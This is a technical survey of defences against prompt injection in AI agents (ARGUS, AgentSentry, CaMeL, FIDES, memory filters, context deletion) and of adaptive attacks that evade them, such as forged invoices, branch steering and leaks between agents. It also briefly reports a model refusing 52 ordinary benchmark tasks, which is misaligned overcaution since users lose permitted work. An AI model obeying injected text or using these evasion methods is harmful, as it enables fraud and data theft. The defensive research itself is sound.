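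ARGUS, a defence proposed by Weng and colleagues, lets the agent read the material and audits its decisions instead. It first uses the user's request to set three conditions on what the agent may do. It then keeps a graph of which texts led to which actions. When new text arrives, a model divides it into spans, checks the graph for earlier support, and labels each span benign or anomalous. For example, if a document cites a company policy to justify a charge, the model accepts the claim only if the agent has already retrieved a policy that supports it.

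ARGUS audits any action that would change something, such as a payment, before the agent takes it. A model traces each value in the proposed action, such as the amount and the account, back to the spans that support it. If any value relies on an anomalous span, a second check determines whether the benign spans alone justify the action. Another check compares the action with the three conditions from the start. If the action fails the audit, ARGUS blocks it and gives the agent a hint about what to verify before trying again. ARGUS blocks the service charge because no earlier evidence supports it, even though a transfer fits the user's request to pay a bill.

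On AgentLure, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8% and used 24% more text than the undefended agent. Benign utility fell from 92.5% to 87.5%, a difference of only two tasks out of 40. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task in only 34.1% of cases with ARGUS, compared with 38.4% without a defence.

ARGUS also can't verify that a complete document is genuine. If an attacker forges the whole invoice, the attacker's bank account may be the only one the agent sees, and every value in the payment will appear well supported. Weng and colleagues suggest signed records and checks on who issued a document, which don't depend on a model's interpretation of the text.

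### Filters that are themselves models

An attacker can try to fool the filter as well as the agent. If the filter is a language model, it has to read the tool result, which can contain instructions for the filter too. An embedding model doesn't follow instructions, but an attacker can tailor an injection to it, as with the résumé written to match a job advertisement. The ARGUS results depend heavily on the model that labels the spans. Without the labelling step, attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time, almost as often as with no defence.

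Qiusi Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks break defences against indirect injection, and newer filters have also done worse against attackers who know how they work. Phan and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of MINE and its settings. The attacker placed two injections, both on the document's topic, at opposite ends of the text to get two chances of passing the filter. Attack success on Llama-3.1-70B rose from 0.55% to 4.76% on short texts, and from 0.43% to 23.20% on long ones. Long texts are probably easier to attack because MINE keeps 40 spans from them, compared with five from short texts, so an injection doesn't have to rank as highly. MINE still led to more correct answers than any other defence in the test.

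Zhang and colleagues' defence, AgentSentry, had trouble with false facts, as tool-result extraction did. After each tool result, a model looks for passages that try to control the agent. The system removes them and checks whether the agent would still propose the same action. None of the 949 standard attacks in a newer version of AgentDojo succeeded on any of the three models tested. Zhang and colleagues then wrote 36 attacks aimed at the defence's own mechanisms. Of these, 19 worked against an undefended agent, and two of those 19 also worked against AgentSentry. Both gave a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction to remove.

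Weng and colleagues gave their attackers the complete design of ARGUS, including its models' prompts, and a record of how it had handled each earlier attack. After the attackers rewrote their injections, their overall success rate rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%. But for messages from other agents it rose from 2.5% to 15.0%, probably because such messages normally include claims about what the user wants, which are hard to check.

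In the adaptive test of ARGUS, the attackers prepared one final version of each injection and the researchers evaluated it once, so 5.9% is probably too low an estimate for an attacker who can keep trying.

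## Deleting prompts and tool results once they have been used

As well as filtering what enters an agent's context, a designer can delete text once the agent has used it. A chatbot may need a customer's message only to look something up, and an agent may need a long web page only for one date. Software can delete the text at a fixed point, so no model has to recognise an attack. But the agent has already read the text by then, so deletion protects only later steps.

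### Deleting the request before writing the answer

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the context-minimisation pattern for direct injections, which arrive in the user's request, a source that many defences trust. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds instructions meant to make it offer a large discount. In an ordinary chatbot, those instructions are still in the context when the model writes the quote. Under the pattern, the model first turns the message into a database query, such as a search for the latest offers. Software runs the query and deletes the customer's message from the context. The model then writes its reply from the search results, and the demand for a discount is no longer in the context to influence the price.

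The customer still has some influence through the query. If the database also holds staff discounts, an injection could make the model search for those instead, so the designer has to restrict what the query can request. A query that stays in the context can also carry instructions if it contains free text. In a similar design for a furniture retailer, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore keep only a sanitised version of the request. In the attack they consider, a customer is tricked into pasting a prompt that tells the chatbot to put the customer's data into a web link. Once the prompt is deleted, the model formats its answer without seeing that instruction. A filter that rejects off-topic messages would be easier to defeat, because an attacker can combine a real furniture question with an unrelated instruction.

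Their third example is a chatbot that answers questions from the official leaflets supplied with medicines. The leaflets are trustworthy, but users may try to make the chatbot say something the law forbids, such as a comment on a competitor's drug. The model therefore only finds the relevant passages, and the user sees those instead of a written answer. In a more user-friendly version, the model summarises the passages without seeing the question. A user can still persuade the model to skip a passage, such as the one listing who should not take the drug, which could make the answer dangerously incomplete even if every sentence in it is genuine.

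### Three strengths of deletion

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare stronger and weaker versions of the pattern in a medical chatbot. A patient describes their symptoms, and the model summarises them and searches a database. If the database has no suitable answer, the model asks a doctor. It then explains the diagnosis to the patient. The database and the doctor are trustworthy, but a patient might inject instructions that make the chatbot misreport what they said.

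The weakest version deletes the patient's message before the model explains the diagnosis but keeps the model's summary of the symptoms. An instruction in the message can survive if the model copies it into the summary. A doctor who reads the summary would probably notice an obvious attack, though models can read some characters that people can't see. When the database supplies the answer, no person checks the summary. The explanation ignores anything the summary left out, which is a modest drawback for the patient.

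A stronger version deletes the summary too, so the explanation depends only on the reply from the database or the doctor. This prevents the patient's message from directly distorting the explanation, but not the summary on which the diagnosis was based. If an injection removes chest pain from the summary, the doctor gives an opinion based on incomplete symptoms. The explanation also can't respond to anything the patient said, such as a worry about a particular illness.

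The third version keeps the summary but restricts it to fixed fields with no free text, which leaves no room for an instruction. The model can still use the recorded symptoms when it explains the diagnosis. This is probably the best of the three versions when the symptoms fit a form, but an unusual complaint may not. The fields can still contain false values, though a patient could also cause that by lying to the doctor. A cautious designer could combine the last two versions by using fixed fields for the search and deleting them before the model explains the diagnosis.

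### How long an injection stays in view

A chatbot that handles one request has an obvious moment for deletion, but an agent on a longer task has none and by default keeps every tool result until the end. In the four-round tasks that Wen and colleagues ran without a defence, early injections were by far the most successful. Their results for shorter tasks help show how much of this comes from the injected text staying in the context. The table groups attack success rates by the number of tool-use rounds left after the one containing the injection.

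| Rounds left after the injection | Two-round tasks | Three-round tasks | Four-round tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | – | – | 60.53% |
| Two | – | 40.26% | 15.38% |
| One | 15.87% | 35.00% | 5.88% |
| None | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Repeated reading can't account for the whole difference. In a four-round task, the agent reads an injection from round three twice, once before its last tool call and once before it decides to stop, and reads an injection from round one four times. If each reading had the same independent chance of success, 5.88% over two readings would imply about 11% over four, well short of 60.53%.

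Some of the rest probably comes from the extra steps left to carry out the attacker's goal, and the tasks probably differ as well. Even with one round left in every case, success ranged from 5.88% to 35.00%. Wen and colleagues don't give the counts, so some of these percentages may rest on very few cases. For example, one success in 17 attempts would produce 5.88%.

The zeros for the final round may even be an artefact of the sorting. If the number of rounds includes calls the attacker caused, an injection that triggers one more call is no longer in the final round.

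*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) also found, in a small experiment, that early injections are the most dangerous. In 460 trials on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, the position of the injection mattered more than its wording or the number of turns the agent was allowed. Cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks. This supports cleaning the first result before the agent reads it, whereas deletion happens only afterwards.

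### Keeping only the latest tool results

Developers usually delete old tool results to save money and keep the agent focused, and any security benefit is a by-product. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) tested deletion on an agent that entered hotel receipts into Microsoft's business software. The agent ran on GPT-5, and a second model played the user and answered the agent's questions. Each of the 50 receipts had 4 to 23 lines, and a task counted as complete only if the amount left to allocate was exactly zero.

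The researchers compared the full history with a version that kept only the last five tool calls and their results. A third version added a short summary of the three most recently deleted messages. The table gives averages over five runs of the 50 tasks, except for the last two columns, which count failures across all five runs. Tokens are the word fragments that models process.

| What the agent could see | Tasks completed | Tokens | Hours | Failures from outdated form data | Failures from stopping early |
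|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1,481,000 | 14.56 | 34 | 9 |
| Last five calls | 79.0% | 535,000 | 5.39 | 6 | 18 |
| Last five calls and summary | 91.6% | 553,000 | 5.79 | 4 | 3 |

With the full history, the agent sometimes relied on an old snapshot of the form and entered the same room charge twice. Pruning old snapshots prevented most of these errors, but the agent could also lose track of the remaining balance and submit the form too soon. The summary gave it a record of what it had already entered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved, from 88.0% with the full history to 92.0% with pruning and 94.5% with the summary, although with pruning it took 10.70 hours instead of 6.20.

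Deletion suits form-filling unusually well because each new snapshot replaces the last. It is less suited to a task such as comparing ten contracts, where the agent may need the first one again at the end.

Lodha and colleagues tested no attacks, and their rule of keeping the last five tool calls would do little against the attacks in Wen and colleagues' table, because it deletes nothing in a task with only four calls. Keeping three calls would remove injections sooner, but without a summary it lowered completion on the hotel receipts from 79.0% to 74.0%. Completion was still higher than with the full history, so a designer worried about injections has some room to delete more.

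### Actions, summaries and memories that outlast the text

Deleting content by age can't undo an action the agent has already taken. An instruction in a calendar entry could make an agent forward private emails in its next step, and removing the entry five calls later doesn't bring the emails back. The same is true of a payment or an overwritten file.

Injected text can also get into the summary an agent keeps of a long task. When the context nears the model's limit, the system asks the model to summarise its progress and starts a fresh context from the summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that this typically happens when the context is 90–95% full. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents work this way, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which warns users that repeated compaction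 can make it less accurate.

The model that writes the summary reads any injections still in the history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that the summary then becomes the agent's only record of the deleted steps and the starting point for the next summary. In later steps, the agent treats the summary's contents as established, whether or not they ever appeared in a tool result. Suppose an attacker's invoice claims that the user has approved a new bank account, and the model includes this in its summary. Deleting the invoice then makes the attack harder to detect, because the agent finds the approval in its own notes with no sign that it came from the invoice.

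Summaries restricted to the agent's own actions would be safer. Lodha and colleagues give an example that comes close, listing the forms the agent opened and the amounts it entered. But a model still writes the summary as free text, so it could still include other claims.

Long-term memory extends the problem beyond a single task, because clearing a conversation doesn't delete records the agent has already saved from it. *MIND* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that stores records of past conversations and retrieves relevant ones later. An attacker plants a record telling it to approve urgent refunds without verification. When a later request causes the agent to retrieve that record, it authorises a fraudulent refund that it would otherwise have rejected. Earlier research showed that an attacker without access to the memory store can use ordinary queries to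 induce an agent to save such records itself.

Liu and colleagues' defence checks each retrieved memory before the agent uses it. A language model converts the user's original request and the agent's state after reading the memory into lists of numbers. A small classifier, trained on normal and poisoned examples, then rejects memories that seem to divert the agent from the request. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the defence reduced one measure of attack success by 58.1%, but that measure still averaged 19.57% across four models. Designers can't rely on such a filter to remove every poisoned memory, and would do better to limit what the agent may save.

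### Removing the text behind a suspicious action

AgentSentry, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, deletes text because of its influence on the agent's next action, regardless of how old the text is. In one of their test cases, a user wants to schedule a lunch. The description of an existing calendar entry tells the agent to read the user's unread emails, forward them to an attacker and delete the sent message. The agent reads this at the start, but it first proposes looking up a contact and then creating the lunch event, as the user wanted. It proposes reading the unread emails only after those two steps.

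AgentSentry finds and tests suspicious passages through trials in which the model can propose tool calls but software doesn't carry them out. In some trials, AgentSentry replaces the user's request with a fixed audit question about whether the tool result contains an attempt to control the agent. It then removes the passage the model identifies and repeats the trials with both the audit question and the user's request. Without the passage, the model still proposed the contact lookup and the lunch event, so these didn't depend on the attacker's text. It no longer proposed reading the emails, so AgentSentry blocked that action, kept the cleaned calendar entry in the context and let the agent finish scheduling the lunch.

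An agent can complete many more tasks by continuing from the cleaned context than by stopping at the first alarm. On 560 attacked office tasks, an agent running on Qwen3-Max completed 92.32% of users' tasks with AgentSentry. A version that raised the same alarms but ended the task completed 55.36%. No attacks succeeded against either version.

The method is less effective when more steps separate the injection from its effect. Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacks that waited before acting, passed through stored memory or were spread over several sources, and 11 succeeded. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 matching tasks that contained no attack.

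Half of the attacks made the agent collect too much material and include it in a message that the user had authorised. Each step looked legitimate, so AgentSentry had to look for a trend over the last three tool results. The trend check reduced the number of these 48 attacks that succeeded from 43 to 7.

The trials slow the agent down. On tasks without an attack, AgentSentry raised the average duration from 17 to 38 seconds and used two and a half times as many tokens.

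### The price of editing the history

Pruning can raise the cost of running an agent even though it shortens the text that the model has to process. An agent sends almost the same history with every request, so providers cache the work already done on it and charge less for the part that hasn't changed. The cache covers only the text before the first change, so if software deletes a tool result near the start, the model has to process everything after it again at full price.

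Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, work out when a deletion pays for itself:

R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

Here B is the number of tokens deleted, S is the number that follow them, R is the number of requests still to come, and c is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. The left side is the saving on future requests, and the right side is the one-off cost of processing the later text again. Suppose the software deletes 1,000 tokens with 5,000 after them, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Each later request saves the price of 100 uncached tokens, but breaking the cache costs as much as 4,500. The deletion therefore saves money only if the agent makes more than 45 further requests. In the car dealer's chatbot, hardly any text follows the customer's message, so deleting the message costs very little.

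Yang and colleagues tested the effect on 201 software-repair tasks. One common method keeps the latest ten tool results and replaces each older one with a placeholder, which changes the history at almost every step. Without a cache discount, this method reduced costs by 19% for the model Qwen3.6-27B and 25% for Qwen3-Coder. When cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, it raised costs by 116% and 87%, respectively. The increase is the more realistic result, because cached tokens cost between a fortieth and a tenth of the normal price in the price lists that Yang and colleagues cite. Lodha and colleagues present their token savings as direct cost savings, but using fewer tokens may not lower costs with a provider that offers such a discount.

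Waiting until the formula predicts a saving, and then removing all the old results at once, brought the cost to within 3% of leaving the history alone. For GLM-4.7-Flash, this method was cheaper than leaving the history alone, because the runs were long enough for the savings to exceed the cost of the deletions. For the Qwen models, it didn't measurably change the share of software problems solved.

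The cheapest schedule is a poor one for security. When the cache price is low, it is cheapest under the formula to remove large blocks early and leave small or recent ones in place, but an email containing an injection may be both small and recent. To remove the email after one use, a designer has to either pay for breaking the cache or keep the email out of the main history from the start.

Agents also fetch deleted material again. When software kept only the latest ten tool results, the agent running on Qwen3.6-27B did this about twice per run. If that material were an attacker's web page, the agent would read the injection again each time.

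## Planning without reading the untrusted data

Deleting an email after use is too late if the model that chooses the agent's actions has already obeyed instructions in it. An agent can avoid this by choosing its actions before it opens the email, or by leaving the reading to a model that has no tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that, in such designs, untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once a model has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can reliably meet this requirement, so they deliberately propose designs that cannot do some tasks.

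### Choosing the actions first

In the strictest design, the action selector, the model only matches a request to an action on a fixed list. A customer-service chatbot might have three actions: fetch a link to the customer's last order, point the customer to the password settings, or point them to the payment settings. Software carries out the chosen action and shows the customer the result. It returns nothing to the model, so text that an attacker has planted in an order record can't affect it. But this also means the chatbot can't respond to what is in the record, for example by offering a refund if the parcel is late.

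In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls in advance. The plan can have several steps, and the model can read their results. If the task is to email today's schedule to John Doe, an injected calendar entry can change only the body of the email. But because one model handles the whole task, the injection could make the model include private details from earlier in the conversation.

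### Passing results along by name

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent between two models. The planner receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, carries out the calls, stores each result under a name, and shows the planner only that name.

Sending today's schedule to John Doe then takes three steps:

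1. The planner asks for today's calendar. The orchestrator stores the entries as VAR1 and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to turn VAR1 into a readable schedule. The orchestrator passes it the entries and stores its answer as VAR2.
3. The planner calls the email tool with John's address and VAR2 as the body. The orchestrator inserts the real text as it sends the email.

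An injected calendar entry reaches only the quarantined model, which receives the day's entries and the instruction to format them. The attacker can make this model leave out a meeting, invent one, or replace the schedule with a message containing a malicious link. John receives whatever the model writes, and if he has an agent that reads his email, the email could carry an injection to that agent. But the injection can't change the recipient or open the user's other emails. It also can't make the quarantined model reveal old messages, because that model hasn't received any.

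The planner in this design can still choose one step at a time. In code-then-execute, it writes the whole program before any tool runs:

```
entries = read_calendar("today")
schedule = quarantined_model("Make this readable", entries)
send_email("john.doe@company.com", schedule)
```

The planner receives the request and the tool descriptions, writes these three lines, and has no further part in the task. The quarantined model receives the same entries as before. An injected entry can still change only the body of the email, so the two designs are about equally safe for this task.

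Programs are more useful when a task has conditions or repeated steps, and a person can inspect a program before it runs. But each condition gives the attacker some influence. If the user wants to email John only when the afternoon is free, the program has to act on the quarantined model's answer about the calendar. An attacker who injects a calendar entry can then control whether John gets the email.

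Keeping intermediate results inside a program also helps agents without a quarantined model. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes this approach for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. A program can pass a long document from one tool to another without adding it to the model's context. This reduces the model's exposure to injections, but protects it fully only if none of the document is returned to it. If the program prints a paragraph and the model reads it before writing the next program, an injection in that paragraph can influence what the model does next.

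### How CaMeL checks the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) combines code-then-execute with checks on the data. The planner writes its program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and sends untrusted text to the quarantined model, which returns values in a specified format, such as a single email address. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable.

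A changed value can still do harm. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the schedule to whoever is chairing the three o'clock meeting. The agent gets the recipient from the calendar, so an attacker who can add or edit an entry could supply their own address.

CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it. The permitted readers of a calendar entry might be the user and the people invited. The entry's description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it. When the program computes a new value, the interpreter carries over the labels of its inputs. An address that the quarantined model extracts from an untrusted entry therefore remains untrusted.

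Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool's inputs and their labels, then allows or blocks the call. For example, one policy allows a password change only if the new password came from the user. An email policy could block any message that would send private data to someone not permitted to read it, which would stop the schedule from going to the attacker.

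The same policy might block the original request. The user asked the agent to send John Doe today's schedule, but if the schedule includes a dentist's appointment, he probably isn't invited to it. The designer has to allow an exception or have the user approve the email. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that policies require expert work and that no method derives them automatically.

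CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at the last step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the program before it runs. It maps the program's possible paths and looks for one that breaks a rule, for example by cutting a computer off from the network before a person approves it. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner and asks for a new program. No tool has run at this point, so the feedback can't contain text from an attacker's email.

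CaMeLoT can check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo in advance. Most of the others depend on facts known only at the time of the call, such as who can open a shared file. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of steps, which CaMeL's policies don't naturally express. In a test built around such rules, it rejected all seven unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one.

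### What the labels can't stop

In November 2026, Dongol used a proof checker to determine what labels add to a two-model agent. In his test case, the agent reads the user's private notes and an email from an attacker. It asks the quarantined model to write a reply from both, then sends the reply to the attacker. The agent counts as secure if it reveals no more than a reference agent that never obeys injections would.

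Without labels, the agent can leak the notes even though the quarantined model can't send anything itself, because an injection can make that model quote them in a reply that the planner was already going to send. If the data is labelled, the reply counts as private because the model had access to the notes when writing it, so the monitor blocks it. Dongol proves that this version is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but the monitor also blocks legitimate replies that reveal nothing from the notes.

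In this case, the planner could avoid the problem by withholding the notes from the quarantined model, since the honest reply depends only on the email. The reply would then count as public, the monitor would allow it, and the model would have no notes to quote. Even with an isolated planner, the agent still needs to limit what the quarantined model reads.

Labels can also miss information that leaks through the program's choices. In another of Dongol's test cases, the program sends the attacker either a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so the label check allows them. But if an injection makes the answer depend on the notes, the attacker learns something about the notes from the number it receives. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values with the conditions that led to them, and its designers intended it to close this gap. Dongol did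 not model that mode.

In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands identify two related weaknesses in CaMeL, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues discuss in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). First, CaMeL's interpreter can miss a condition's influence when the program doesn't take the branch. Suppose a program sets the recipient to John and changes it to Mary only if a calendar entry names her as his deputy. If the entry doesn't name her, the recipient stays John and keeps its trusted label, even though an attacker could have caused this by editing the entry. Second, when a program fails, CaMeL can ask the planner for another. Whether a policy blocked the first program may depend on private data, so repeated attempts can reveal information.

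User approval can fill some of these gaps if the user approves the exact message. Dongol shows that approving only the use of the email tool is unsafe, because an email triggered by an injection can use up the approval before the intended email is sent. If the user approves the exact text, the attacker receives only approved messages, although their timing may still reveal information.

### How much an isolated planner can still do

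Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of utility in CaMeL's original AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest, but Wen and colleagues later found a large loss when they ran CaMeL's published code on the same benchmark with GPT-4o-mini. No attacks succeeded, but benign utility fell from 63.54% without a defence to 29.97% with CaMeL, and token use rose from 0.82 million to 6.09 million. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to its long programs, its repeated attempts after errors, and its extra calls to the quarantined model.

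Wen and colleagues blame the low utility on rigid execution paths. That is probably only part of the reason, because stronger planners lose much less under the same restriction. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared five models in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to specialists. Their MultiAgentDojo benchmark divides AgentDojo's tools among the specialists, while AssetOpsBench contains tasks in industrial equipment management. These are the shares of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, with no CaMeL policies switched on:

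| Model | MultiAgentDojo, undefended | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, undefended | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 64.3% | 20.5% |

The MultiAgentDojo figures for Fable 5 cover only the 45 tasks it didn't refuse. It refused the other 52, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a test of prompt injection.

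On MultiAgentDojo, the three older models completed about half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, much like GPT-4o-mini in Wen and colleagues' test. GPT-5.5 kept about 85% of its original score. A planner that can't see the results has to predict them, which weaker models do badly. But Fable 5 lost 21 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, so a strong model doesn't guarantee a small loss.

CaMeL's policies can reduce utility further. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 tasks, and policies blocked at least 17 of the other 48. Stronger planners might find permitted ways to do some of the blocked tasks, but others may need different policies.

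### Letting the planner look

CaMeL's planner has to commit to a program before it sees any data. In FIDES, a Microsoft system from Costa and colleagues, the planner chooses one step at a time. According to Foerster and colleagues, FIDES replaces tool results with variable names in the history the planner sees. The planner can therefore react to what has happened so far without reading the results.

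FIDES can also let the planner read some data, such as true/false values, depending on labels and data types. Dongol describes the general rule that a call can go ahead only if the decision to make it rests on trusted input. If the planner reads the calendar entries, its context no longer counts as trusted, and a strict policy would stop it from emailing John. It can still send him the schedule if it leaves the entries in a variable.

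Dongol proves a guarantee for a broader version of this restriction. If a monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back, then an injection that makes a single tool call can't reveal more than the reference agent could, whatever the plan. The proof doesn't cover a model whose decision about when to obey depends on a secret. In a long conversation, the agent can regain its tools in a fresh session that keeps none of the untrusted text. One test agent leaked data after it regained its email tool with an old email still in its context.

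Withdrawing tools makes an agent less useful. For example, an agent that has to read an email and then answer it loses the email tool just before it needs it. Dongol's criterion doesn't measure this loss because the reference agent loses the tool too, and by that criterion even a monitor that refuses every call is secure.

### When the next step is in the data

Foerster and colleagues point out that neither CaMeL's planner nor FIDES's can carry out a sequence of actions that exists only in untrusted text, such as the tasks in a to-do list. A program can handle a few expected kinds of task, such as paying a bill or booking a room, by having the quarantined model classify each item. It can't handle unexpected kinds, and if it can pay bills, an injected item may trigger a payment.

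Most of the failed tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests involved a version of this problem. An agent often found it needed another step only after seeing a tool result. An ordinary agent could then add the step, but a CaMeL agent could follow only the branches already in its program.

In several AssetOpsBench tasks, programs also ran on the wrong data. When a specialist agent couldn't find records for the requested equipment or dates, it returned similar records instead, and the coordinating agent's prewritten program used them without detecting the difference. Checking the dates would catch some of these errors, but the planner has to include the check before it knows that records are missing.

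Tools with unknown output formats cause a more basic problem. A calendar tool might return a list of events with separate start times, or a single block of text. An ordinary agent can see which it has received, but CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle the result before seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of the output to every tool in both benchmarks. CaMeL's original tests needed the same addition, and a reproduction without it would probably score lower.

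They consider this a modest, one-time job, which is fair for a company with a fixed set of tools but less practical for an agent that uses unfamiliar tools or visits arbitrary websites. The program can instead send the raw result to the quarantined model and ask for one value, such as a price. This works without a known format, but it adds another model call and another answer that an attacker can falsify.

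### Planning clicks without seeing the screen

The restriction is especially severe for an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, because such an agent normally takes a screenshot, chooses a click, and looks again. In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents. The planner writes a program before seeing the screen. A quarantined model that can read images then finds buttons and answers questions about what is visible.

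The planner uses a method called NOVA to write programs that can handle different screens. At each stage, the program gets a description of the screen from the quarantined model and checks whether an expected condition is true before acting. If the browser isn't open, for example, the program follows a branch that opens it. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run.

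The researchers tested the method on 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. An agent that used the small model UI-TARS to read the screen completed 11 of them within three attempts without NOVA, and 35 with it. Replacing UI-TARS with another model changed the results little, so the quality of the planner probably matters more than the choice of model that reads the screen.

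Foerster and colleagues report that isolation preserved up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of the 109 tasks that the undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed, the isolated version completed 62, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, it completed 31, or 28%. A user would need some way to recognise the successful attempt, and a failed one may already have changed files or settings.

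They also report that isolation raised UI-TARS's score on the full benchmark from 24.4% to 29.0%, but the improvement depends on allowing three attempts. On the first attempt, the isolated agent completed 51 of the 339 automatically gradable tasks, fewer than the 60 the undefended agent completed.

A version based on FIDES did about as well as the CaMeL version on the set of 60 tasks. It completed 33.3% on the first attempt and 66.7% within five, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for the CaMeL version. It resent the full history to the planner at every step, so it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many.

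Neither version prevents what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which an attacker makes the agent follow a branch that the planner wrote for a legitimate purpose. Many web tasks include a step that looks for a cookie notice and closes it. In one attack, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model returned the fake notice's position, and the agent carried out the click already in its plan, which took it to the attacker's website.

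CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because a click can close a notice or submit a payment, depending on what is on the screen, whereas an email tool always sends email. The researchers instead compared the screenshot with the web page's underlying structure and used a second model to check the first. Versions of their attacks got past both checks. Stricter checks caught more attacks but also interrupted more ordinary tasks.

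### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a system in which agents instruct one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent got the applicants' details from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary in its instructions to a notification agent.

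An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two planners did not receive it, so it did not change their programs. But the notification agent treated the coordinator's whole message as a request from its user. Its planner read the injected instruction and wrote a program that sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to Julie. Each agent had kept untrusted data away from its own planner, but the injected instruction became trusted when one agent passed it to another.

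The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data when one agent calls another. The coordinator's message can include an instruction such as "send the supplied summary to Julie", but nothing that came from a tool. The summary goes in a separate variable, with its labels attached, and the notification agent's planner can't read it. The interpreter enforces this separation, so the coordinator can't break it by mistake.

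On MultiAgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents had passed from one agent to another in this way. The further loss of utility from multi-CaMeL varied by model. GPT-5.5 completed 73.2% of ordinary tasks with separate protection and 66.0% with multi-CaMeL, while GPT-4.1 fell from 38.1% to 24.7%. Fable 5 stayed at 84.4% on the tasks it didn't refuse.

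None of the 949 attacks in this benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the results show no security benefit for that model, only a drop in completed tasks from 86.6% to 66.0% with multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this does not mean the model is immune, because adaptive attacks in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

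## Isolated helper models that return only declared fields

A planner that can't see tool results has to write its program without knowing what they contain, and many of CaMeL's failed tasks come from this. In a less restrictive design, a separate helper model reads the results, and the planner sees the helper's answer only if it fits a schema (a declared list of fields and types). The planner can then choose each step based on what it has learned, and an attacker's words reach the planner only if they fit into one of the fields.

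### One helper for each file

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the simplest version the map-reduce pattern, after a method for splitting large computations across many machines. Their invoice-finding agent uses this pattern. In the map step, a separate copy of a model, with no tools, reads each file and answers "yes" or "no". In the reduce step, the agent collects the files marked "yes" and emails them to the accounting department.

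An ordinary agent reads all the files in one context, so a malicious file could change how the agent treats every other file. Under map-reduce, a malicious file can change only the answer produced from it.

The reduce step needs protection too. Ordinary software can combine the answers by a method that one false answer hardly affects, such as counting. A model with tools can also combine them if software first checks that each answer has a harmless form, such as a number. In the invoice example, a model writes the email, so it must attach the files without opening them. If it reads them to write a covering note, the attacker's text is back in the context of a model that can send email. Even a list of file names could carry an injection.

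Map-reduce suits work that divides into independent pieces. To screen résumés, a model can turn the job requirements into criteria, and a separate copy of the model can then score each résumé against them. An applicant can inflate their own score but can't lower a rival's. If the recruiter also wants a written comparison, the planner writes a sentence with blanks for values such as the difference in two candidates' years of experience, and a program fills them in from the helpers' answers. The pattern is less useful when the pieces depend on one another. A helper that sees only one invoice can't tell that another file contains a corrected version of it.

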